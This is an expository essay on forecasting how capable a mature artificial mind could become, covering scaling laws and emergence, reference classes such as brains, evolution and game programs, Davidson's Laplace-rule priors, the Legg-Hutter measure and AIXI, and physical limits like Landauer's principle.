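A forecaster could instead try to predict task scores directly from training loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some tasks improve steadily as models grow, while others plateau and some get worse. Average loss can hide differences that affect task scores, because two models can have the same average even if one predicts numbers better and the other predicts names better. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast a model's scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped formulas.

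That is accurate enough to be useful to a developer. But the network learned from the training histories of existing models, and no such histories exist for tasks that no model can do yet or for kinds of models that nobody has trained.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that models with similar training compute can differ widely on the same task, partly because of training after the main phase. It proposes estimating the score developers can attain with a given amount of training compute, which is a more modest aim than predicting each model's score.

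### What deserves the name

Krakauer and colleagues think both sides of the metric dispute use the word "emergence" too loosely. In physics and biology, the word refers to a system becoming organised so that a shorter description of it works, whether or not the change is sudden. For example, an engineer can describe flowing water by its pressure and total mass and ignore the individual molecules.

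They would reserve the word for cases where a model succeeds at a task because it has formed new, simplified internal representations. They list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

- adding more components produces a new internal organisation;
- the system changes abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and needs a new description afterwards;
- the model compresses information and makes use of the compressed form;
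- it finds new basic elements in which to encode patterns;
- abilities from one task help with others.

On this view, a leap in a test score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell whether it has occurred. What the network has learned matters for extrapolation, because a model that had learned many separate tricks might add correctly and still fail on an unfamiliar problem, whereas one that had found a general rule would be more likely to solve it.

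### An experiment on jaggedness

A network's internals are easiest to study when researchers know exactly what the network needs to compute. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) built a game small enough to list all 24,435 of its boards. Each board yields five sums, and the first determines whether the board is low, neutral or high. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board doesn't change it. The switch sets the odds for the next board, which a network of about 40,000 parameters has to predict. The network needs the first sum and a memory of the switch to predict these odds, but not the other four sums.

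Tsiokos trained the network only on prediction, then used a simple classifier to test which sums could be read from its internal state. The classifier recovered the first sum on 97 to 98% of boards. It recovered the other four on 24 to 37% of boards before training and 5 to 10% afterwards. The network had learned to represent the arithmetic clearly where its predictions depended on it and poorly elsewhere. When Tsiokos changed the game so that all five sums mattered to the prediction, the classifier could recover all five.

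The network's predictions were also uneven in accuracy. Its average error was less than a thirtieth of the pass mark, but on some specially built sequences its odds were as wrong as if it had the switch in the wrong position. In a later version, 433 of the 473 misread boards had a first sum close to a boundary between categories.

Tsiokos identified some of the causes by changing one thing at a time. One network had learned to output the sums but didn't use that output in its predictions. Connecting the output to the predictions reduced misreadings by a factor of between 1.3 and 17. The form of the information also mattered. Three runs that received the exact sums with a separate input for each possible value misread 2 boards in total, while three that received the same sums as ordinary numbers misread 448. Networks could also lose what they had learned. After one more training step on prediction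 alone, networks that had computed every sum correctly got only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test cases right.

Gans's model of jaggedness attributes errors to gaps in what a system knows. In Tsiokos's experiment, networks with identical training data differed greatly in their failures, so gaps in the data can't be the whole explanation. However, Tsiokos tested only tiny networks on one kind of game, with three runs per condition. Because the experiment varied the training conditions rather than the size of the networks, it doesn't show whether larger networks become less jagged.

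### Two scaling hypotheses

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two claims about scale. The weak scaling hypothesis is that error falls as a power law as compute grows. Researchers can test it by training a bigger model, and it would be false if the error stopped falling. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that this hypothesis can't be falsified in its current form because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when, so if a larger model shows nothing new, its supporters can still expect new abilities from the next one.

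Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's second complaint is that nobody has shown that language models' scores on different tests rise and fall together, as people's do. They think this makes a model's IQ score close to meaningless. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a later study of benchmark scores, reports a strong general factor, which partly answers the complaint but doesn't show that a test of, say, social understanding measures that ability in a machine.

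The argument is convincing against the hypothesis as stated, but it depends largely on the word "unexpectedly". A supporter could drop the word and predict that models below a certain loss will pass a certain test, and that prediction could fail. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin similarly recommend that researchers register their predictions before training the model. Until supporters do this, the strong hypothesis is compatible with almost any result, so it can't provide much evidence about a mature mind.

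### How far the curves reach

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula by fitting it to smaller training runs and predicting the losses of runs with up to 50 times the compute. The formula had fitted the full set of data well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Genewein and colleagues give growth rates for hardware and spending that imply compute rises 3.75-fold a year, so a 50-fold gap is about three years of growth. Their faster figure for effective compute doesn't apply here because it includes better algorithms, and a scaling law holds the algorithm fixed.

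Some regularities carry over from one training method to another. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that learn by filling in missing text instead of predicting the next token. As with ordinary language models, the best model size and the best amount of data grew at about the same rate as the computing budget increased, but the new models needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data for a given budget. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), researchers used curves fitted to agents playing the game Craftax to guide the training of a larger agent, which set a record of 54.0%. A new method may well have its own scaling law, but researchers have to run experiments with it to find the constants.

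Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula could forecast how well a larger model would predict text, but it had no term for the reinforcement learning that later taught models to reason at length. If a mature mind comes from a method that nobody has invented yet, today's formulas will have no term for it either. Once somebody invents the method, researchers can train small models with it and fit a curve within months.

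## Brains, evolution, game programs and past technologies as reference classes

Nobody can observe a mature artificial mind, but a forecaster can treat things that resemble one in some way as a reference class and use what happened in those cases as a first estimate. For example, a human brain is a working general intelligence, evolution is a process that improved brains, and chess programs went from beginner's level to far above the world champion.

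The method works well for ordinary plans. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example of Christmas shopping. People predict more accurately when they will finish if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine this year's shopping in detail.

Every case belongs to many reference classes. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 40-year-old woman who is a surgeon and rides a motorcycle is to die within ten years. Women her age, surgeons and motorcyclists all have different death rates. The insurer could count only people who belong to all three classes, but there are few of them, and adding more facts about her would soon leave her as the only member. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The class of mature artificial minds is empty, so a forecaster has to choose among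 much wider ones.

The choice of reference class can determine the answer. Yudkowsky describes three people who each compared a coming leap in machine intelligence to the class they found obvious. The inventor Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The economist Robin Hanson chose the rare jumps in growth that came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and estimated that after the next jump the economy would double every week to every month. A participant in an online discussion chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which have come true.

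### Brains

Joseph Carlsmith's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), estimates how many arithmetic operations a second a computer would need to do what a brain does. One of his methods counts the signals that cross synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain has between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$ synapses, and an average synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 signals a second. If imitating one signal takes between 1 and 100 operations, a computer would need between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ operations a second. After comparing several methods, Carlsmith thinks that $10^{15}$ is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. He puts the chance that a computer would need more than $10^{21}$ at under 10%.

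Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about $10^{15}$ low-precision operations a second. If Carlsmith is right, a single chip has had enough raw speed to match the human brain for years but lacks the software.

Brains also learn from much less data. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) estimates that people encounter about 100 million words, whereas a modern language model trains on about ten trillion, or 100,000 times as many. A person would need 240,000 years to read ten trillion words. People also see and touch things, but Ganguli doubts that looking at more objects could explain how people came up with relativity and quantum mechanics. He gives more credit to teaching. Adults choose what a child learns and in what order, and children run their own experiments, while a model in its main phase of training gets random sentences from the internet.

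Evolution presumably gave the brain a head start, but it can't have passed on much knowledge of the kind found in books. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes. Much of what the genome contributes to learning is therefore probably a good method for doing it.

The energy gap between brains and AI systems depends on what is compared. A brain runs on 20 watts, while training a large language model can take tens of megawatts, a gap Ganguli puts at six orders of magnitude. But those figures measure power, not total energy, and a brain takes decades to learn. Thirty years at 20 watts uses about 5 megawatt-hours, while 100 days of training at 20 megawatts uses 48,000, or about 9,000 times as much. Developers can also run as many copies of a model as they like after training it once, and an H100 chip draws 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain.

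Human brains form lasting memories, and they can learn advanced mathematics from 100 million words while running on 20 watts. Both abilities are therefore physically possible, so a mature artificial mind should be able to match them.

The main weakness of brains as a reference class is that they give only a lower bound on how well a designed system could perform. On some tasks, such a system can do much better. Yudkowsky notes that the chess program Deep Rybka 3 was far stronger than Garry Kasparov while running on 2.8 billion operations a second. By Carlsmith's estimate, Kasparov's brain did the equivalent of about 350,000 times as many.

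### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, used such estimates in her draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020) to forecast when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI with 2020 methods, lowered that amount to allow for better algorithms, and estimated when somebody could afford the computation still needed. The report shaped much of the debate about AI timelines in the following years, though it is now mostly of historical interest.

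Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI. The lifetime anchor assumes that training takes as much computation as a human brain does while growing up. At $10^{15}$ operations a second for $10^9$ seconds, or about 32 years, that is $10^{24}$ operations. The evolution anchor counts the computation done by all nervous systems over animal evolution, about $10^{41}$ operations. Cotra adjusted the lifetime figure upwards and still gave that anchor only 5% of the weight. The evolution anchor got 10%, and most of the rest went to estimates in between. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

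GPT-4's training took about $2\times10^{25}$ operations, 20 times the unadjusted lifetime anchor. GPT-4 did not transform the economy as the industrial revolution did, so a brain's lifetime of computation was evidently not enough with the methods of the time. This is not very surprising, since Cotra put little weight on the idea, and it is not evidence against the higher anchors. It is also weak evidence against Carlsmith's estimate, because brains may learn better than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 may not even have passed the anchor. If the brain needs $10^{17}$ operations a second, the top of the range from Carlsmith's counting method, a lifetime comes to $10^{26}$, five times what GPT-4 used.

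In 2013, Yudkowsky objected to forecasts based on when computers would reach a certain power. Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, so he saw no fixed threshold. Cotra allowed for better algorithms but had to guess how fast they would improve, and a tenfold error in that guess shifts every anchor tenfold.

### Evolution

The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky uses this to argue against the common claim that each further step in intelligence takes many times as many resources as the one before. If that were so, he reasons, our ancestors should have needed vastly larger brains or vastly more time for each improvement. But the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took 1.8 million.

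He concedes that these dates are a crude measure, since nobody chose the three species to mark equal steps in ability. His argument from energy is better. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could have gone to muscles or the immune system. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking on 19%. If more thinking were of little use, selection would have favored using the saved energy elsewhere, and brains would have shrunk. They grew instead, so for most of that history extra thinking must have been worth the increasing energy it required.

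Yudkowsky adds that no other species comes close to human intelligence. He argues that if improvements had become steeply harder, the leading species would have slowed down and others would have nearly caught up, much as many species are about equally poisonous. He infers from all this that a process far more intelligent than natural selection, such as researchers who can redesign their own minds, could quickly go well beyond the human level.

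One reply is that much of what looks like human intelligence is culture. People in the eleventh century had essentially the same brains as we do, but they had no vaccines or computers because they lacked the nine centuries of knowledge accumulated since. A chimpanzee lacks that knowledge too, so comparing the moon landing with a chimpanzee's achievements greatly exaggerates the difference between one human brain and one chimpanzee brain.

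A toy calculation makes the reply more precise. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a share $r$ of everything it knows. The stock then settles at

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}.$$

If each generation adds one unit of knowledge and half of the total survives each handover to the next, the stock levels off at 2 units. If 90% survives, it levels off at 10, and if 99% survives, at 100. Individuals are equally inventive in all three cases, so a modest improvement in language and teaching could have produced most of the human advance. If our ancestors already made that improvement, a smarter machine can't repeat it for a similar gain.

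The calculation also supports the other side. At $r = 1$ the stock never levels off, and computers can copy what they store almost perfectly. Yudkowsky accepts that our species crossed a threshold when it began to accumulate knowledge, but doubts that such a young species is already 99% of the way over it. People pass on skills slowly, through speech and years of schooling, while an AI could give a copy everything it has learned. He also points to abilities that people lack, such as rewriting their own source code.

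Neither side can settle this from the fossil record, because only one species went to the moon, and it had bigger brains, better language and a larger population all at once. The record does show that human-level intelligence didn't need a hundredfold increase in brain size. Beyond that, it gives hardly any quantitative guidance, as Yudkowsky admits, and certainly none about where improvement would stop.

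### Programs that passed the best humans

In a few narrow fields, programs have gone from incompetence to well beyond human ability. AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical evidence about AI, measured how long programs took to cross the human range in some of these fields. For games, this means going from beginner level to beating the best player. For ImageNet, a test in which programs name the object in a photograph, it means going from the accuracy of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

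| Task | Time to reach the bottom of the human range | Time to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Almost none | About 49 years |
| Go | Up to 19 years | About 30 years |
| Image recognition | Over 14 years | About 3 years |

The crossing took about fifty years for one task and about three for another. If these three tasks are the reference class, we can't give a narrower estimate than that range for a new task.

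The programs all kept improving after they matched the best humans. The highest human chess rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and the best programs are rated above 3500. A player rated $D$ points below an opponent has an expected score of $1/(1+10^{D/400})$ per game, so Carlsen at his peak would score about 3 points in 100 games against a program rated 3500. (This is approximate, because programs earn their ratings mostly against each other.) In Go, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016. The next year its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days and then beat the version that had played Lee 100 to 0. ImageNet left less room for improvement, because a trained person missed only about 5% of the images with five guesses each, but by 2020 the best networks missed under 2%.

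The program Chinook has reached the limit of skill at draughts. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues, who built it, proved in 2007 that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly, and Chinook can no longer lose. It is the closest thing to a mature artificial mind that anyone has built, though only for one board game. Its play is only slightly better than that of the best human. Marion Tinsley, the long-time world champion, lost just a handful of games in more than forty years.

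The gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance varies widely from task to task. It was tiny in draughts and large in Go, and nobody knows what it is in physics or diplomacy. The weakness of this reference class is that all its tasks have fixed rules or agreed answers. A Go program can play itself millions of times to find out which moves win, but a program can't test peace treaties that way.

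### Past technologies

Some people expect AI to reach great ability in one sudden leap, so it helps to know how often other technologies have leapt. *Discontinuous progress in history* (AI Impacts, 2020) examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly contributed more than a century of progress at once, measured at the earlier trend's pace. They include the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic and the George Washington Bridge in New York. The largest was the first nuclear weapon, worth about 7,000 years of earlier progress in explosive energy per unit of weight.

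AI Impacts found ten jumps in 37 trends, but this overstates the base rate because it looked for trends in which it suspected a jump. The result also depends on the measure used. Nuclear weapons, for example, brought no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

A worse problem for AI is that a jump counts as large only relative to the trend before it. Explosives had improved very slowly, so one invention could match millennia of progress at the earlier rate. METR's time horizon has been doubling about every 131 days. At that rate, a jump worth a century of progress would take 279 doublings, multiplying the horizon by about $10^{84}$. Even a ten-year jump would multiply it by 250 million. AI could therefore change the world abruptly without appearing on a list like this one, because its ordinary progress is already so fast.

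### Goals that researchers have not reached

A forecaster could also ignore everything about AI except that people have tried to build a general one for a long time and failed. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), another Open Philanthropy report, works out what that fact alone implies. Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far. Let $p$ be the chance of success that one would have given the first year of research. After $n$ years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

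$$\frac{1}{1/p + n},$$

and the chance of success at some point in the next $m$ years is

$$\frac{m}{1/p + n + m - 1}.$$

AI research got its name at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, 70 years ago. Laplace's own rule corresponds to a first-year chance of 1/2, which gives $10/(2+70+9)$, or 12%, for the next ten years. A first-year chance of 1/2 seems far too high for such an ambitious project. After looking at classes such as famous mathematical conjectures and ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to develop, Davidson prefers about 1/300. That gives $10/(300+70+9)$, or 2.6%.

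The starting date matters too. Someone could argue that serious attempts began only in 2012, when neural networks took off, so there have been 14 years of failure.

| First-year chance | Next ten years, counting from 1956 | Next ten years, counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 12% | 40% |
| 1/50 | 8% | 14% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The starting date matters a great deal if the chance of success in the first year is high, but hardly at all if it is low, because a few decades of failure would then be expected anyway.

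Davidson also tried counting growth in research effort or computing power instead of years, so that a period in which the field doubles in size counts for more than one in which it barely grows. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8%, roughly twice the estimate from counting years with a first-year chance of 1/300.

Davidson's method deliberately treats every year without AGI as the same kind of failure, so a forecaster gets the same answer whether the best system is a pocket calculator or GPT-6 Astra. This weakness makes the method reasonable only as a starting point. It also requires agreement that AGI has not yet been reached, and Agüera y Arcas thinks that researchers reached it by 2023.

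### Human experts

People differ greatly in skill, and the gap between ordinary and excellent judgement gives some idea of how much better judgement could become. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* applies research on expertise to that question. It divides expert thinking into recognising patterns and mentally simulating how a situation will unfold.

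Practice produces experts only where feedback is clear and quick. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants become good at their jobs, but stockbrokers and clinical psychologists often don't, because the events they predict follow few stable patterns or because they rarely find out whether they were right. An AI would face the same obstacles, and greater intelligence would not let it find patterns that don't exist.

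But a pattern can exist without anyone having found it. Predicting the weather was mostly guesswork until scientists developed modern meteorology. Sotala thinks human behaviour may be similar. Even simple programs have judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did.

His evidence on simulation comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest on world events. The contest used the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect foresight to 2, with random guessing scoring 0.5. After the first year, the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others scored 0.37. On questions with two possible answers, those scores correspond to always giving the correct answer a probability of 65% and 57%. After the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07, which corresponds to 81%. They also predicted events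 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead.

The superforecasters were part-time amateurs with many questions to answer, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. Sotala takes this as a sign that small improvements in thinking can greatly improve foresight. People's mental simulations usually contain only about three causes and six steps, possibly because working memory can't hold more. Computer models can have thousands of variables, so a machine that could build them for any subject might have much better foresight than we do.

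It is hard to say how much further. Forecasts of political events become little better than chance at three to five years, and in chaotic systems small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, a measurement ten times as accurate extends a useful forecast by only about a week, and one a thousand times as accurate extends it by about 20 days. Still, Sotala sees no obvious reason why more intelligence should stop helping just at the human level. Human brain size is limited partly because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which has nothing to do with how predictable the world is.

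That argument is convincing, but it supports only the conclusion that minds more capable than ours are possible. The contest figures compare people with other people, so we can't infer from them how well a mind with a thousand times our working memory would do.

### Choosing and weighting classes

Yudkowsky suggests trusting a reference class when the new case resembles the past cases about as closely as they resemble one another. This year's Christmas shopping easily passes this test, and next year's language model probably does too. A mature artificial mind fails it for every class discussed here, since it differs from a brain, a chess program and a telegraph cable at least as much as they differ from each other. When sensible people each find a different class obvious, the new case is usually too different from the past ones.

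A forecaster should also ask what caused the pattern in the old cases and whether that cause will still operate. Human engineers produced Moore's law by working at human speed. Anyone who extends it unchanged into a period when machines design the chips assumes that the designers' speed makes no difference. This question underlies much of the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky over whether to rely on past trends or on models of their causes.

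When several reference classes remain plausible, a forecaster should adjust the weight on each according to how well it would have predicted what has already happened. With Davidson's first-year chance of 1/2, the probability of 70 straight years of failure was 1 in 71. With his first-year chance of 1/300, it was 81%. Someone who found the two equally believable in 1956 should by now put only 1.7% of the weight on the first, which gives a ten-year forecast of 2.8%. Keeping the weights equal would give 7.5%, almost three times as high.

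Most of these classes, including Davidson's formula, Cotra's anchors and the list of sudden jumps, concern when AI will reach some level or how abruptly. Those three would be the same whether the limit lay just above human ability or a million times beyond it. Human evolution is mainly evidence about how ability rises, and only up to the human level. Brains supply a minimum for what a mature AI could do. Game programs are the only cases in which people have watched a machine surpass the best humans and, in draughts, reach the limit. They deserve the most weight in estimating how far the limit lies above human ability, and they show that the distance depends on the task.

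## Mathematical and physical limits on intelligence

Chinook's builders could prove that the program had reached the limit of play at draughts because the game has fixed rules and a finite number of positions. Setting a limit for intelligence in general first requires defining perfect play when the game could be almost anything. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a definition that covers every game a computer could simulate.

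### A score over all computable worlds

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and responds with actions. The environment is everything it deals with, and along with each observation it returns a reward, a number between 0 and 1. A card game, an exam or a job can all take this form. The score is

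$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that turns everything that has happened so far into a next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
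- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence, or Legg-Hutter score.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ produces the same four numbers and then 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an IQ test.

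*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in weighting them. There are infinitely many environments and only finitely many below any given complexity, so the weights have to shrink towards zero as complexity grows, or the weighted sum could be infinite. But they don't have to shrink by exactly half with each extra bit of complexity.

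To see how the score works, suppose only three worlds exist. In each, the agent chooses between a left and a right lever ten times and receives a reward of 0.1 each time it chooses the correct one. The programs in this example are much shorter than real ones would be.

| World | Lever that pays | Program length | Weight | Reward for always pressing left | Reward for the ideal learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
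| A | Left every time | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | Right every time | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C | Left and right in turn | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **Weighted total** | | | | **0.28** | **0.42** |

Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, would score very low on the full measure. It excels in one fairly complex environment, which has a tiny weight, and fails to exploit even the simplest patterns anywhere else.

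### The agent with the highest score

The ideal learner in the table is a miniature version of AIXI, the agent that maximises the Legg-Hutter score. AIXI works in three steps.

1. It starts with a prior, a probability for every computable world in proportion to its weight. In the toy case, the weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, so their probabilities are 57%, 29% and 14%.
2. It updates these probabilities after every observation. If the left lever pays on the first press, B is impossible, and A and C rise to 80% and 20%. In worlds with an element of chance, a surprising observation makes a world less likely without ruling it out.
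3. It plans, choosing the action with the highest expected total reward over all the worlds that remain and everything that might happen in them.

In the toy case, AIXI presses left twice unless the first press fails. It loses one press in world B and one in world C before it can identify which world it is in. An agent told which world it was in from the start would score 0.44, but no agent without that information can score above 0.42.

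Planning matters more in another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward each turn. Climbing earns nothing, but on the next turn the agent slides down and earns a large reward. An agent that considers only its next reward stays at the bottom and collects a total of 1/16, while one that keeps climbing collects 1/3. Planning also makes AIXI explore. It tries an unfamiliar action when it expects the information to increase its later rewards, and it stops experimenting once it knows enough.

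The theory also limits how fast any mind can learn. If a world has no randomness and the learner always predicts whatever the majority of the remaining weight predicts, every mistake eliminates at least half of that weight. The true world started with weight $2^{-K}$ and is never eliminated, so the learner makes at most $K$ mistakes. If the rules of a world take 1,000 bits to write down, the learner will make at most 1,000 mistakes, however long it runs. Genewein and colleagues point out that, on average over all computable worlds, no predictor needs less data than this kind of learning, known as Solomonoff induction. This limit applies to a mature mind too, although a mind suited to one particular world can do better there.

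Nobody can run AIXI, because no general method can find the shortest program that describes a world. A computer would have to rule out every shorter program, and it can't always tell whether a program that is still running will eventually stop. Even if somebody supplied the length of the shortest program for every world, planning would still be infeasible. With two possible actions and two possible observations per turn, there are $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$, ways for the next fifty turns to go.

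Programs can approximate AIXI, and the approximation improves with more computing time. But each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs to consider, so brute-force search soon becomes impractical. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a computer could likewise only approach the true value of this measure, which makes it difficult to build a practical test.

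According to Genewein and colleagues, training a huge network to predict internet text resembles a limited form of AIXI's first two steps, and the software that makes a model search and plan resembles the third. They take this as some reason to think that current methods could reach ASI without hitting a fundamental barrier, though they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. One can't tell from the resemblance how much computing this would take.

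### The choice of reference machine

Complexity depends on the computer that runs the programs. On another computer, world B might take two bits to describe and world A three. An agent that always pressed right would then outscore one that always pressed left, even though neither agent had changed.

The choice of machine is fairly harmless for prediction alone. One machine can simulate another with a fixed amount of extra code, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that AIXI cannot have such a guarantee. A predictor can recover from its mistakes, but AIXI also acts, and its actions may lead it into a trap, meaning a situation it cannot escape.

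Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe a world in which one first action leads to maximum reward forever ("heaven") and another leads to none ("hell"). Some reference machine gives this world 99.9% of the weight. If intelligence is measured using that machine, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. An AIXI built for a different machine could easily choose the wrong action and get the low score.

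They also show how to make AIXI dogmatic. Suppose its prior gives a 99% chance that breaking a certain rule leads to hell. As long as it obeys, it never sees evidence against the threat. It therefore keeps obeying whenever it expects obedience to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward, even if the rule is to do nothing. A dogmatic AIXI could predict only one bit in three correctly for as long as it runs, which is worse than guessing at random.

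Defenders can say that such machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the machine can change how agents compare, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. But nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Requiring a machine to imitate a standard one with a short program leaves open which machine should be the standard. It also might not exclude much, since the dogmatic machine with the 1% threshold can imitate an ordinary one with seven extra bits.

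Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. One version of AIXI with added exploration approaches the best possible average reward, whichever machine its designer chose. To do so, it has to take actions that are, by its own estimate, probably very damaging or dangerous. It can even meet this standard by falling into a trap, because it then does as well as any agent can from inside the trap.

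Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Each reference machine has a highest score, but nobody has shown that any one machine is the right one. For a mature mind with vast amounts of data, the prior, which depends on the reference machine, would matter much less for familiar predictions, but it would still matter for an action that nobody had tried and nobody could undo.

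### A mind inside its own world

AIXI's hypotheses include only computable worlds. Because AIXI is not computable, none of those worlds can contain AIXI itself or a rival of the same kind. A real mind runs on hardware that somebody could unplug, and it may have to deal with other minds like it.

To predict a rival, an agent needs a set of possible rivals that includes the true one. Enlarging the set doesn't solve the problem, because the rival bases its behaviour on its own set of possible opponents. Each time one agent enlarges its set, its behaviour changes and the other has to enlarge its set too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) extends the theory so that an agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. It proves that a predictor exists which can reason consistently about worlds containing agents that use the same predictor, though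 the proof doesn't show how to build one.

The extension changes what counts as rational. For example, two identical copies of an agent might each have to choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Under standard game theory, each copy should defect, because defecting scores higher whatever the other copy does. The embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. Many decision theorists object that choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the copy to cooperate. Until they settle this, there is no agreed standard of perfect play for minds that interact with their equals.

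### All worlds or ours

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by universal AI. A program with built-in knowledge of roads would drive better on Earth, although it would do worse in worlds unrelated to driving. Legg and Hutter similarly wonder whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

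Genewein and colleagues reply that AIXI is a learning method, so a fair comparison would be with another learning method given the same data. An AIXI trained on all the available driving records would drive better than one with no training. They accept that a specialised method may still outperform AIXI on a particular set of tasks, and say that AIXI overtakes it only when the set becomes broad enough.

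The objection is a good reason not to rank present systems by this score. It is weaker against using AIXI as an ideal for a mature mind, which would presumably have access to everything people know about their world. But it means that the difference between two minds' Legg-Hutter scores is a poor guide to how much more one could accomplish in our world.

### What physics allows

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing resources out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. But a real mind needs energy, space and time, and Genewein and colleagues name four physical limits that would apply to it.

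| Limit | What it restricts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | How fast information travels | 300,000 km a second |
| Landauer's principle | The energy needed to erase information | $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules per bit at 300 K |
| Bremermann's limit | How fast a given mass can compute | About $1.4\times10^{50}$ bits a second per kilogram |
| Bekenstein bound | How much information fits in a region with a given amount of energy | About $2.6\times10^{43}$ bits for one kilogram within a radius of one metre |

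Landauer's principle is the easiest to compare with a brain. Erasing one bit at absolute temperature $T$ takes at least

$$E = k_B T \ln 2,$$

where $k_B$, Boltzmann's constant, is $1.38\times10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this gives $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules. A brain's 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, would pay for

$$\frac{20}{2.9\times10^{-21}} \approx 7\times10^{21}$$

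erasures a second. That is seven million times Carlsmith's estimate of $10^{15}$ operations a second for the brain.

The comparison is generous, because one arithmetic operation can involve erasing many bits. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, 20 watts would still be enough for 7,000 times as many operations as the brain needs on that estimate. Present hardware is far less efficient than the limit allows. An H100 chip uses about $7\times10^{-13}$ joules per operation, some 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. The limit applies only to erasure, and a computer could in principle work without erasing anything, so it isn't a strict ceiling on computing.

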